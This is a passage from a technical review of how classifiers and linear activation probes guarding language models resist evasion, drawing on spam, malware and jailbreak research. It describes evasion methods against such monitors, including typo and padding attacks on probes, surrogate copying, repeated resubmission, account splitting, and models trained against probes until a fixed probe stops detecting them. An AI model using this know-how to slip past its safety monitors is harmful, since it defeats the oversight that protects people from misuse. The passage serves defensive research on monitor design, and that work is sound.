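They trained and tested the classifier on more than a million programs. It caught 62% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%, a detection rate about 13% lower than that of an ordinary classifier with all the features. Both the discarded features and the monotonic rule contributed to this drop, so the rule alone may have lowered detection by less.

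The guarantee also depends on judging correctly what attackers can do. Incer and colleagues kept features about digital signatures because they considered it hard for a malware author to get a trusted one. Microsoft lists several malware families whose authors got trusted signatures, in many cases by posing as legitimate businesses. Microsoft's own monotonic classifiers ignore signatures.

Microsoft added the first of these monotonic classifiers to its Defender antivirus service in late 2018 and later had three in use. They caught less malware overall than its ordinary classifiers, so the company ran both kinds and combined the results. It reported that one monotonic classifier blocked malware that nothing else had caught on an average of 200,000 devices a month. Using both kinds avoids some of the loss in accuracy, but if a low score from the ordinary classifier can outweigh a high one from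 the monotonic classifier, adding innocent features may help the attacker again.

Non-negative weights alone don't give a linear probe this protection. Adding a word to an email raises a count. Activations, however, can be positive or negative, and zero doesn't mean that something is missing. Adding a harmless sentence raises some activations and lowers others, including some that count towards a flag. A designer can make any linear probe's weights non-negative by reversing the sign of some activations, without changing any verdicts.

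Sparse autoencoders may offer a closer equivalent to words. These small neural networks convert activations into a longer list of numbers, called features. Most are zero, and usually none are negative. Researchers have already built classifiers on these features. If a classifier used only non-negative weights, an extra harmless feature couldn't lower the score by itself. But the surrounding text could still weaken the harmful features, and the malware and spam experiments don't show how often that would happen.

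Probes can more easily resist text added at the end. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* proposes a malware classifier that reads a log of a program's behaviour. Each new line can raise but never lower the probability that the classifier assigns to the program being malicious. A probe behaves similarly if its verdict depends on the highest token score so far. In most chat models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the text before it, so later text can't change the scores of earlier tokens, whatever the signs of the probe's weights. Text placed before a harmful request can still change the request's scores.

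### Choosing features with the attacker in mind

Designers often discard most of the available features before training, to save computation. This can make evasion easier, because the detector then relies on fewer features. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by choosing the set of features that maximised

accuracy + λ × hardness of evasion

Hardness of evasion is the smallest number of changes that gets a malicious example past the classifier, averaged over malicious examples. The number λ sets how much weight hardness gets in the total. In the spam experiment, the procedure began with no features and added one word at each step. For each remaining word, it trained a filter with that word added and simulated an attack on it. It then kept the word that gave the best total.

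The researchers started with 500 words and trained linear SVMs on 2,500 emails. They compared their method of choosing words with the usual one, which considers only accuracy, for sets of 100 to 400 words. The resulting filters did not differ significantly on unaltered mail. When a simulated spammer could change up to 20 words per message, those built with their method always caught significantly more spam at a false positive rate of 1%. But they were still far from secure. Zhang and colleagues noted that 20 changes could be enough to evade a filter almost every time, even for a spammer who knew only which words it used and had trained a surrogate on 500 emails.

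The results for malicious PDF files were less clear. The researchers used a nonlinear SVM, started with all 114 features and removed them one at a time. Their method did better in most cases, but few of the differences were statistically significant against an attacker with full knowledge. The simulated attacker could add content to a file but not remove any, and the method mostly kept features with higher values in malicious files, which made it similar to the monotonic approach without an explicit rule.

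Choosing 100 words out of 500 one at a time means comparing about 45,000 sets of words, with training and simulated attacks for each. This computation happens before the filter goes into use, so it doesn't slow down the finished filter.

Probe developers make similar choices when they decide which layers to read. The candidate probes would be quick to train. Cunningham and colleagues trained linear probes so quickly that they could test several variants at once on the same activations. Simulating the attacks is harder, because the attacker has to change a prompt and can't set activations directly. When attackers can't control features directly, Zhang and colleagues suggested simulating only a fixed set of changes to real objects. A probe developer could apply known disguises to harmful prompts and compare how well each choice of layers still detects them. Zhang and colleagues tested only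 emails and PDF files, so it is untested whether this would make a probe harder to evade.

### Training changes tested on probes

Cunningham and colleagues examined three choices in probe design: which layers to read, whether to average scores over neighbouring tokens, and which tokens to emphasise in training. They trained linear probes on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 and tested them on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these people had contributed to the training data. The researchers set each probe's threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave a harmful answer and the probe never raised a flag.

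About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe read activations from every layer, and probes that read fewer layers did worse. This resembles the malware researchers' advice to rely on many features, but the experiment doesn't show that the reason is the same. Different layers may contain different information about a request, which would help on ordinary traffic as well as against attackers.

Probes did worst when training treated each token separately and weighted all tokens equally. Averaging scores over neighbouring tokens and emphasising the highest-scoring tokens each reduced the number of successful attacks, and combining them worked best. The best averaging window was about 16 tokens, and much shorter or longer windows did worse. Using more than about a quarter of the available training examples brought no improvement.

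The researchers also tried training the probe on its highest score so far, so its estimate of harm could never fall during an exchange. This matches how the detector is used, since one flag is enough to stop an answer. But each training example then adjusts the probe only through its highest-scoring token, which can make learning difficult. To address this, they also tried introducing the rule gradually. Neither version performed as well as the combination of averaging and emphasis.

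All these comparisons used the same fixed collection of attacks. Nobody tried to evade each version of the probe in turn, so the results show which probes best recognised existing jailbreaks, not which would be hardest for a determined attacker to evade. In spam filtering, the maximum entropy filter that Lowd and Meek tested caught more ordinary spam than naive Bayes but was easier to evade with queries. Cunningham and colleagues warned that developers who rely only on synthetic tests may end up fitting their detectors to a limited set of cases. The team's later tests with human attackers covered whole systems of safeguards, so they don't separate the effects of individual changes to the probe.

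A more direct approach is adversarial training, in which developers attack a detector and add the successful attacks to its training data. For a probe, this would mean finding prompts that score low but still produce harmful answers. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that automated attacks could provide better training data for their classifiers, but left this to future work.

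## Does frequent retraining keep a detector ahead of its attackers?

A developer who can't anticipate every disguise can wait to see which ones attackers use, then retrain the detector on those. This works very well when attackers keep using the same disguise, and a few examples may be enough. If they keep changing disguises, success depends on how soon the developer notices misuse that the detector missed. Fitting a new probe is quick, so most of the delay is likely to come from finding and labelling the misuse.

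### Retraining on padded spam

Lowd and Meek considered several defences against good-word attacks and found that only frequent retraining was effective. If spammers overuse a good word, a filter that learns from recent mail stops treating it as a sign that a message is legitimate.

To test this, they split their 10,000 test messages into two halves. In the first half, they padded each spam message with words from a list of 1,000 good words, one at a time, until it got through. If 100 words were not enough, they left the message unpadded. They then retrained both filters on the original 500,000 messages plus this half, duplicated to give it more weight, and compared the old and new filters on the second half. The table shows the difference between the amount of spam blocked under attack and the amount the original filter blocked without an attack.

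| | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Original filter, words from the quick search | 62.52% less | 99.76% less |
| Original filter, words from the longer search | 87.22% less | 99.94% less |
| Retrained filter, words from the quick search | 0.02% more | 0.30% more |
| Retrained filter, words from the longer search | 1.38% more | 0.15% less |

Of every 10,000 spam messages that the maximum entropy filter normally blocked, it stopped only 6 under the strongest attack. After retraining, it stopped 9,985. The retrained filters also blocked slightly more unpadded spam than the originals. Non-negative weights, by contrast, had made spam filters less accurate on ordinary mail.

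The attacker in this test never responded to the retraining. A real spammer would search for new words, and the quick search needed only a few thousand queries. Lowd and Meek wrote that they assumed, and hoped, that filters could retrain faster than spammers could find new lists. They also had labels for all 5,000 messages in the retraining half, which a working filter would have to collect from its users. They used test data to choose how many times to duplicate those messages, which probably made the retrained filters look a little better than they were.

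### How malware detectors decay

Detectors also need retraining because data drift weakens them, even if nobody tries to evade them. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured this with 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They tested Drebin, the linear detector described earlier, and MaMaDroid, which examines how the functions in an app call one another. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) with recall (the share of malicious apps that the detector flags):

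F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test apps mixed at random across all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Malware comes in families of closely related programs. A random split usually puts some members of each family in the training data, so the detector has trained on relatives of the malware in the test. In real use, new families keep appearing. In the realistic test, Drebin missed 3,851 malicious apps and wrongly flagged 965 benign ones.

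An unrealistic share of malware can also hide a detector's poorer performance on newer apps. When Pendlebury and colleagues made 90% of the apps malicious in both training and testing, MaMaDroid scored 0.96 even though the test apps were newer than the training apps. For the same reason, a probe tested on a dataset where half the requests are harmful could look much better than it would on real traffic.

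The researchers then retrained the detectors every month. To summarise two years of monthly F1 scores, f_1 to f_N, they used the area under the curve over time:

area under time = (1/(N − 1)) × Σ (f_k + f_{k+1}) / 2, for k from 1 to N − 1

A perfect detector that never decays scores 1. Because labelling every app is expensive, the researchers also tried labelling only the apps the detector was least certain about.

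| Apps labelled each month | Labels over two years | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Least certain 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Least certain 5% | 3,589 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Least certain 25% | 17,989 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

About 30 well-chosen labels a month gave Drebin more than half of the improvement it got from labelling everything. But even with every label, it stayed well below the 0.91 it had scored on the random split. Full labelling would take almost 100 labels a day, and Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can manage 80. The experiment also favoured the defender by using antivirus verdicts that had already settled, which takes about a year.

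Probes show a similar drop in performance when they are tested on unfamiliar data instead of a random split. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) used 29 public datasets to train and test probes that recognise malicious prompts. Accuracy was above 99% with a random split, but averaged between 77% and 81%, depending on the probe design, when they tested on an entire dataset left out of training. At a 1% false positive rate, their simplest linear probe caught 97.4% of malicious prompts under the random split, but only 38.9% on the left-out datasets that contained both harmless and malicious prompts. Like prompts from next year, prompts from an unfamiliar source test a probe on material unlike its training data, though the two tests aren't the same.

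### Retraining on altered features or on real apps

Defenders can make their own training examples instead of waiting for real attacks. For malware, altering a list of an app's features takes much less work than altering the app itself, which must still run. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (Berger, Dvir and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the altered lists work as well for training.

The researchers retrained each detector in two ways, using 40 malicious apps each time. In one, they altered the apps' feature lists, either at random or by searching for a change that lowered the detector's score. In the other, they altered the apps themselves. They then altered 100 other malicious apps and counted how many each retrained detector caught.

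| Detector, and what the attacker altered | Not retrained | Retrained on altered features (random, search) | Retrained on altered apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, code, first method | 65% | 69%, 80% | 90% |
| Drebin, code, second method | 80% | 85%, 78% | 92% |
| Drebin, permission requests, first method | 42% | 55%, 53% | 88% |
| Drebin, permission requests, second method | 47% | 53%, 59% | 84% |
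| MaMaDroid, program structure, first method | 0% | 0%, 0% | 77% |
| MaMaDroid, program structure, second method | 0% | 0%, 0% | 96% |

Retraining on altered features improved Drebin's detection by at most 15 percentage points and didn't help MaMaDroid. It lowered detection by as much as 11 points in a neural-network version of Drebin. Berger and colleagues explained that altering a feature list can train a detector on apps that could never exist. The structural changes to the apps moved values between MaMaDroid's features in patterns that the simulated changes used in retraining didn't reproduce.

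Retraining on real altered apps sometimes helped against other kinds of alteration too. After Drebin was retrained on apps with altered permission requests, its detection rate for apps with altered code rose by 9 to 29 percentage points. But retraining it on the second kind of code alteration didn't help against the second kind of permission change. Retraining the neural-network version on altered code lowered its detection rate for altered permission requests by 5 to 7 points, though with only 100 test apps, differences this small could be due to chance. None of the retraining noticeably reduced performance on unaltered apps.

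An edited set of activations is the probe equivalent of an altered feature list, and a developer can produce many of them without writing any prompts. The Android results are a reason to prefer real disguised prompts as training data, even though they take longer to collect. The results don't show how a probe would fare against an attacker who adapts, because the attackers in these tests didn't change their methods in response to retraining.

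### When the model changes

An update to the language model can also make retraining necessary, because a probe's weights are specific to one model's activations. But an old probe can work almost as well on a new model that was trained from the old one. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four open models with 450 prompts, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model, and a reasoning model made by training the original on text written by a stronger reasoning model. In the successors, the direction in activation space that separates unsafe from safe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. Yet the probability that a probe ranked a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one changed by only −1.1 to +2.7 percentage points.

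A linear probe can still work after such a turn because its score, w·x + b, depends only on the part of the activations that lies along w. If the safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of equal spread, a probe keeps cos θ of the separation between them after a turn of θ degrees, or 87% at 30 degrees. On the reasoning models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation available to a newly trained probe. Tsatsos suggests that some of the turn was in directions the probe ignores.

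The threshold carried over less well. On a separate set of benign prompts that sound harmful, the probes flagged 29% to 42% at their default threshold on the original models, and 38% to 68% at the same threshold on the reasoning models. So a developer who keeps an old probe after a model update should at least remeasure its false positive rate.

Moving an ordinary probe between unrelated models doesn't work. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, swapped probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose activation lists have the same length, and the probes did no better than chance. Their alternative describes each text by how its activations compare with those of several hundred fixed reference texts, called anchors. For activations u and an anchor's activations v, the probe receives the angle

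arccos(u·v / (|u| |v|))

Every model can process the same anchors, so a probe trained on these angles can run on a different model without new labels. In safety monitoring, such probes kept an average of 85% of their above-chance performance when transferred within a group of six models. On models from other families, results ranged from good to barely above chance, and the losses were larger at a fixed false positive rate. A developer might use the method to monitor a new model temporarily, but would still need labelled examples to check that it worked.

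Large changes to a model can defeat a fixed probe without removing the information that a new probe needs. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes training models against a probe so that they learn to produce activations with low scores. A fixed probe soon stopped detecting the harmful answers, but new linear probes fitted after every update could still find the harmful signal.

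### Moving the place where a probe reads

Collecting more training data isn't always the best response to a newly discovered weakness. David and colleagues found this with typing mistakes, which a language model usually understands easily. Their linear probe read only the activations at the last token of the user's message. When they added an average of 3.3 small mistakes per message, clustered near the end, the share of malicious prompts that the probe caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4% at a 1% false positive rate.

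This happened because a typo rotated the activations at the mistyped token by 43 to 56 degrees, but the effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. A typo therefore disturbs a probe most when the probe reads the activations right after it.

The researchers compared two repairs, both of which involved retraining the probe. The first added random typing mistakes to the training data. The second left the training prompts unchanged but appended about 30 tokens of fixed text to the user's message, and the probe read the activations at the end of that text. The system then discarded the extra text and answered the original message.

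| Probe | Caught without typos | Caught with typos | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4% | 85.4% | 12.0 points |
| Trained on text with typos | 97.5% | 93.8% | 3.7 points |
| Reads after the added text | 99.3% | 98.7% | 0.6 points |

Moving the reading position closed 95% of the gap. Training on typos closed about 70%, even though the training data contained the same kinds of mistakes as the test. With the added text, the developer also doesn't need to predict which mistakes users will make.

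This weakness matters less for probes that use the whole message, as those at Google DeepMind and Anthropic do. In the same test, three designs that combined information from every token lost at most half a point. When about half of the words contained a typo, the designs that gave most weight to the most informative tokens lost about 4 points, and the one that averaged over all tokens lost 17. David and colleagues tested fixed patterns of mistakes, so the results don't show how well either repair would work against someone searching for a way around it.

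### Who moves faster?

Language-model developers can also retrain in response to newly discovered jailbreaks. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) simulated this with six jailbreak strategies and a guard model that checks each prompt. Starting from one successful example of each strategy, they had another language model write 1,000 imitations of each, aimed at different harmful requests. They then trained the guard on these imitations together with harmless prompts.

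The success rate of new attacks using the same strategies fell more than 240-fold, and that of variants the guard had not seen fell more than 15-fold. The guard refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. Without the imitations, 12% of attacks still succeeded on average, compared with about 1.3% with the full set.

Another defence in the study, a linear classifier, gained less from retraining than the guard did. It was a logistic regression on a numerical summary of the prompt, so it resembles a linear probe. Training on the imitations only roughly halved the success rate of attacks against it, and its protection weakened more on unseen variants than the retrained guard's did. A separate model produced the summary, so a probe that reads the monitored model's own activations might do better or worse.

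*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports similarly fast recovery. Existing guards blocked as few as 12% of jailbreaks unlike those in their training data. A guard designed to recognise unfamiliar prompts and learn from them blocked all the tested jailbreaks after a median of two updates, but became less accurate on the kinds of prompt it was originally trained on.

In both studies, the defender adapted last. Peng and colleagues tested the retrained guard on variants it had not seen, but nobody had designed those variants to beat it. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), a guard that stopped nearly all of a fixed attack failed in about one in three episodes when the attacker adapted and the guard did not. In *NetGuise* (2026), a study of network traffic, both sides retrained in turn. The classifier did better against the attacker each round, but its risk of flagging legitimate traffic also grew.

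How well retraining works depends on how quickly the defender responds to new disguises. Suppose an attacker takes A days to find a new disguise, and the defender then takes D days to notice it and block it. If this cycle keeps repeating, the attacker has a working disguise for D / (A + D) of the time. With A = 10 and D = 2, that share is about 17%. If the defender takes 20 days, it is about 67%, even if retraining the detector takes only an hour of those 20 days.

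For a probe, the slow part is probably noticing that an attack has succeeded. People who receive padded spam can report it because they didn't want it, but someone who has obtained dangerous instructions from a language model has no reason to tell the company. The company must find the exchange by other means, such as a slower classifier or a human reviewer, and it may take an expert to decide whether a technical answer was harmful. The attacks it finds will also tend to be those its other detectors recognise, so a probe retrained on them may improve little at detecting others. Peng and colleagues assumed that an after-the-fact check could identify successful jailbreaks, and recommended bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report them.

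Retraining on recent attacks also exposes a detector to poisoning, which *Rapid Poison* (2026) studies in rapid-response systems. A company that retrains automatically therefore has to check its new training data, which takes more time.

How much a delay matters depends on what an attacker can do before the defender catches up. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may be inadequate if a single answer can cause substantial harm. Rapid response has a better chance against misuse that requires many exchanges over a long period, because the company can block the disguise before the attacker has everything they need.

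## Does it help to hide verdicts, randomise them or limit queries?

Developers can also make a detector harder to study by keeping its scores secret, making its verdicts partly random, or limiting how many queries each user may send. Research on spam filters and paid prediction services suggests that hiding scores slows attackers but seldom stops them, and that randomness does little against someone who can keep trying. Query limits can help more, provided the developer can tell which queries come from the same person.

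### Secrecy and educated guesses

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtained it, as long as the key stayed secret. Security engineers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle. It allows some secrets, but they should be easy for the defender to replace. An army can issue a new key much more easily than it can design a new cipher.

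A linear probe's weights would make a poor secret key, even though a developer can fit new ones quickly. A key has to be random so that nobody can guess it from knowing what the cipher is for, but a classifier's weights follow from its task and training data. A spammer who trains a filter on similar mail will get roughly similar weights.

This is why Lowd and Meek doubted that secrecy could protect a spam filter. The best of the guessed word lists described earlier worked without any test messages, and the method used to make them resembles a naive Bayes filter's own calculation. With the filter's exact training data and settings, the spammer could have calculated its exact weights. Public collections of news articles and spam gave a usable approximation.

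Keeping a probe's weights secret probably protects it better than secrecy protected those filters. A probe fitted to one model generally doesn't work on an unrelated one, so an attacker can't approximate the weights just by training another probe on similar prompts. However, the attacker only needs a prompt that gets through, and a disguise that works on one model's probe might also work on another's.

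### The Proofpoint case

Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial mail filter, wrote spam scores into email headers, which mail programs normally hide. In 2019 researchers showed that outsiders could collect these scores and train a copy of the scoring model. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, the researchers used what they learned from the copy to get malicious emails past the live system. Neither AVID nor NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the US government's public record of the flaw, gives a success rate, so the case is evidence that the method worked but doesn't show how often.

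Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) accepted that all versions of the product were affected but rated the severity low, at 3.7 out of 10. The company objected that the product did not use the copied score, an intermediate one, directly to block spam. Proofpoint also updated its spam rules every five minutes. Most customers ran a newer engine as well, which adjusted its scores in real time for each recipient, so a batch of old scores would not describe how that engine behaved.

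The scores could reach outsiders through bounce messages. If a customer's own mail server returned an email because the address didn't exist, the returned copy could include the header with the scores. Proofpoint recommended that customers check recipients' addresses earlier to prevent these bounces. Customers could also turn off the header without affecting the filtering, but they had mainly used it to see Proofpoint's scores in their other software.

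The feature therefore helped attackers as well as honest customers. An AI company would face the same choice if business customers asked to see its detectors' scores, for example to find out why their staff's requests kept failing.

### Copying a classifier from its answers

Tests on commercial prediction services give a better idea of how much hiding the score helps. These services let customers train a classifier, then charge them for each prediction. Many returned confidence values (the classifier's estimated probability for each possible answer) along with the answer. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) measured how many queries it took to copy such classifiers with and without these values.

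An attacker who sees precise confidence values can solve for the weights of a logistic regression, as described earlier, using one more query than the model has features. For six test classifiers with between 2 and 112 features, this took 41 queries on average, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. The researchers also copied classifiers they had trained on Amazon's live service. Copying one of these took 1,485 queries and about two and a half minutes, and cost about 15 cents.

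Withholding the confidence values made this calculation impossible, but it did not prevent copying. Using the answers alone, the researchers could make copies that agreed with the originals on more than 99% of test inputs. This took an average of 827 queries, about 20 times as many as the calculation had needed, which would have cost about 8 cents at Amazon's price. Lowd and Meek's older procedure needed about 2,050 queries on average.

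Rounding the confidence values helped even less. In tests on classifiers that chose among several answers, rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect. Rounding to two or three made the copies less accurate, but still far more accurate than copies made from the answers alone. Small neural networks were harder to copy without confidence values, and it took an average of 108,200 queries to reach about 99% agreement.

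A probe should be harder to copy than any of these linear classifiers, because it has thousands of weights and the users of a closed model can't see the activations that those weights multiply. Tramèr and colleagues tested a mild version of the second obstacle, in which the service itself converted customers' data into features. Lowd and Meek's procedure doesn't work in that situation, but the method that needed 827 queries lost little accuracy. However, the conversion simply turned each category into a set of yes-or-no features, and a language model's activations are much harder to reproduce from outside.

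A surrogate that reads the text of prompts wouldn't need the activations, but it would imitate the whole system of safeguards rather than the probe alone. The 20-fold increase in queries may also matter more for a probe than it did for Amazon's customers. Sending 827 ordinary prediction requests is cheap and looks innocent, but that many requests for help with a weapon would probably attract attention.

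### Adding noise

A defender might try to stop an attacker learning from verdicts by making them unreliable. Lowd and Meek considered a filter that gives inconsistent answers. It would defeat their own search procedures as written, but they expected it to fail in general. An attacker can send each test message several times and go by the majority verdict.

Suppose a filter reverses one verdict in ten at random. An attacker who tests a message once is misled 10% of the time, but one who tests it five times and takes the majority verdict is misled only about 0.9% of the time. If the filter used to flag 0.1% of legitimate mail, the reversals raise that to about 10%, and someone who sends an ordinary email once can't average out the errors.

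The defender could instead add noise only near the threshold, where verdicts are least certain anyway. Lowd and Meek pointed out that the attacker could then infer from inconsistent answers that a message was close to the threshold, and that this noise too might only force the attacker to send more tests.

Randomness also helps attackers who learn nothing from the answers and simply try again. If a detector catches a particular harmful input with probability p on each attempt, independently, the chance that it catches all N attempts is

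P(caught every time) = p^N

If a randomised detector catches each attempt independently with probability p = 0.99, it catches 100 attempts in a row only about 37% of the time, so an attacker can keep submitting the same input until it gets through. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, named this the "nag factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in. Repetition doesn't help against a detector without randomness, because it gives the same verdict on the same input every time.

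One test used an image classifier that adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. When the attacker could resubmit the same picture, the randomised classifier became less robust than a version that reused the same noise every time, even with 100 copies in each vote.

Lucas and colleagues also built non-random versions of three randomised defences and attacked them with full knowledge of how they worked. Two were about as robust as the originals. The third, using one fixed noise pattern, resisted 67% of attacks, compared with 88% for the random original, but alternating between three fixed patterns closed the gap. The researchers concluded that the protection came mostly from features other than randomness, such as combining several predictions, and advised designers to avoid randomness where possible.

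Even a probe with no randomness of its own may flag a prompt on one attempt and pass it on the next if it also reads the model's answer. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers.

### Switching between classifiers

A defender can randomise without deliberately giving wrong verdicts by training two classifiers and choosing one at random for each input. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, worked out when this is worthwhile. They first proved that if a defender can efficiently learn a single classifier from examples, an attacker who sees enough of its verdicts can efficiently copy it to any desired accuracy.

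Switching limits the accuracy of the copy. Let Δ be the share of inputs on which the two classifiers disagree, and p the probability of using the first. If the attacker copies whichever single classifier best fits the verdicts, then

error of the copy = Δ × min(p, 1 − p)

The error in the attacker's copy is largest when the defender uses each of the two classifiers half the time. If the filters disagree on 10% of messages, the copy would then be wrong about 5% of the time.

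Vorobeychik and Li then considered a targeted attack, in which the attacker creates one message that evades one of the classifiers. The attack always succeeds if the defender happens to use that classifier. If the defender uses the other one, they assumed that it succeeds with probability 1 − Δ. This gives

success when targeting the first classifier = p + (1 − p)(1 − Δ)

success when targeting the second classifier = (1 − p) + p(1 − Δ)

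When a defender chooses randomly between two classifiers, the attacker targets whichever one the defender uses more, so the defender does best by using both equally often. The attacker's success rate then falls to 1 − Δ/2, where Δ is the rate at which the classifiers disagree, regardless of which is more accurate on ordinary inputs. With 10% disagreement, it falls from 100% to 95%.

The gain from switching between classifiers is small because good classifiers mostly agree. Two classifiers that each misclassify 1% of inputs can disagree on at most 2%, so the attack would still succeed at least 99% of the time. In the researchers' experiments on email, switching between two filters made them harder to copy, but the advantage shrank as the filters got more training data and became more alike.

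For indiscriminate attacks, which affect many inputs without choosing them carefully, the best policy was usually to use the more accurate classifier without randomising. Vorobeychik and Li put most spam closer to this category, and emails written to deceive a particular person closer to targeted attacks. Someone who rewrites a single dangerous request until a model answers it is also making a targeted attack.

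This analysis covers just two classifiers and assumes that the attacker tries to evade only one of them. Vorobeychik and Li acknowledge that an attacker whose message evades both would always succeed. They also assume that the classifiers disagree about disguised messages as often as about ordinary ones. If a message made to evade one classifier never evaded the other, switching between them would block half of all attempts, not 5%.

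The formula for success also covers only one attempt. If an attacker can resend the same message, each attempt has an even chance of being checked by the classifier that the message evades. Even if the other classifier always caught the message, at least one of five attempts would get through about 97% of the time. Running both classifiers on every input and flagging it if either one fires would remove this opportunity, but would cause more false alarms. Linear probes need so little computation that there is little reason to run only one.

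Experiments with randomised detectors have produced mixed results. Yang (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, found that adding randomness when training and using a method based on many decision trees made it more robust on spam and network-intrusion data. But Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, still evaded several malware detectors at high rates, even though the detectors regularly changed their configuration.

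### What a query costs

Query limits work by making a disguise take more effort to find than it is worth. In Lowd and Meek's two examples, a spammer who wants to get 10 million emails past a filter can reasonably send 100,000 test messages, or one for every 100 deliveries. If the filter protects only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 tests may be too many, because that is ten for every account.

Limiting how fast each account can send messages only partly solves the problem, because a spammer can test many words at the same time. The limit may also have to be very low, since Lowd and Meek's quick search found 100 good words with fewer than 1,000 queries in more than 60% of its runs.

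A spammer earns very little from each delivered email and has to spread the cost of testing over millions of them. But someone who wants instructions for a weapon may need only a few good answers and may be willing to put a lot of effort into each. The cost of testing is therefore a weaker deterrent, and it matters more whether the company notices the failed attempts and acts before one succeeds.

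A few extra attempts can greatly increase an attacker's chance of success. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports that prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that a model processes, succeeds about half of the time when attackers get ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time, and a limit of three would reduce the overall success rate to about 19%. But attackers learn from their failures, so their later attempts probably succeed more often than their early ones.

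### Recognising a search in progress

A company can also look for signs of an attack in a user's queries. Attackers searching for a small change that alters an image classifier's verdict usually send long series of nearly identical pictures. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a defence that stores each user's recent queries and compares every new one with the 50 most similar. If the average difference is too small, the defence reports an attack and the company closes the account. The researchers set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures sent in random order.

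They counted the accounts an attacker would lose to detection. Two standard attacks always succeeded, but they set off the detector an average of 288 and 6,377 times. If a new account costs $1, the attack with fewer detections costs $288, or $14,400 if each account needs a separate verified identity that costs $50. When the researchers disguised the queries of the more heavily detected attack, it still set off the detector at least 100 times on average.

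Later research was less encouraging. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and Hooda, 2023) shows that adapting existing attacks to more recent stateful defences raised the attacks' success rate from almost 0% to almost 100%. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks such a defence can detect at a given false positive rate.

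The methods don't transfer easily between fields either. In *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023), query-sequence detectors from other areas did much worse on malware, although a version designed for malware reduced evasion by more than 80%. Honest use would also be harder to recognise with prompts. The simulated honest user in the image experiment sent unrelated pictures, but chatbot users often rephrase a question several times because the first answer was poor, which looks much like an attacker trying different wordings to evade the detector.

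No defence of this kind can detect an attacker who searches only on a surrogate model and sends just the finished input. Chen and colleagues therefore recommended combining their defence with one against surrogate attacks.

### Accounts and identities

*The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) points out that defences that track queries also assume a company can link those queries to identifiable users who don't cooperate much with one another. An attacker who splits a search across many accounts leaves only a small part of the pattern in each.

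AI companies suspend accounts for misuse. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk, discussing the companies' reports on criminal users, argues that they catch and ban many of these users but can't eliminate the problem. A banned user can usually open another account easily, and a company can't ban anyone from a model that runs on the user's own computer.

Identity checks would make bans harder to escape. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published by the research organisation GovAI in August 2026, lists access control and monitoring as the two kinds of safeguard developers apply when deploying a model. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes giving only verified users access to sensitive material. The text of a request often can't show whether the person asking is a researcher or an attacker, and anyone can claim a good reason in a prompt. The proposal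 leaves the verification method open, and that method determines how much a replacement account would cost.

### Blocking openly or flagging silently

When a probe visibly blocks an answer, the user knows immediately that it flagged something. An attacker can then change the wording and try again, learning each time whether the new version is blocked. If the block comes partway through an answer, the attacker can also tell roughly what triggered it.

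A probe that silently flags an exchange reveals much less, because the user gets an answer and can't tell whether the company has recorded a warning. But this means an attacker gets the answer too. A spam filter can accept a message and put it in a junk folder without the sender knowing, whereas a chatbot can't withhold help without the user noticing. Like rapid retraining, silent flagging works better against misuse that takes many exchanges, because the company can gather evidence and then close the account.

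Silent escalation avoids part of this problem, because a second classifier decides whether to block before the user has the full answer. In the Anthropic cascade described earlier, at least 109 of every 110 escalations ended without a flag, so a user who receives an answer can't conclude that the probe cleared the prompt.

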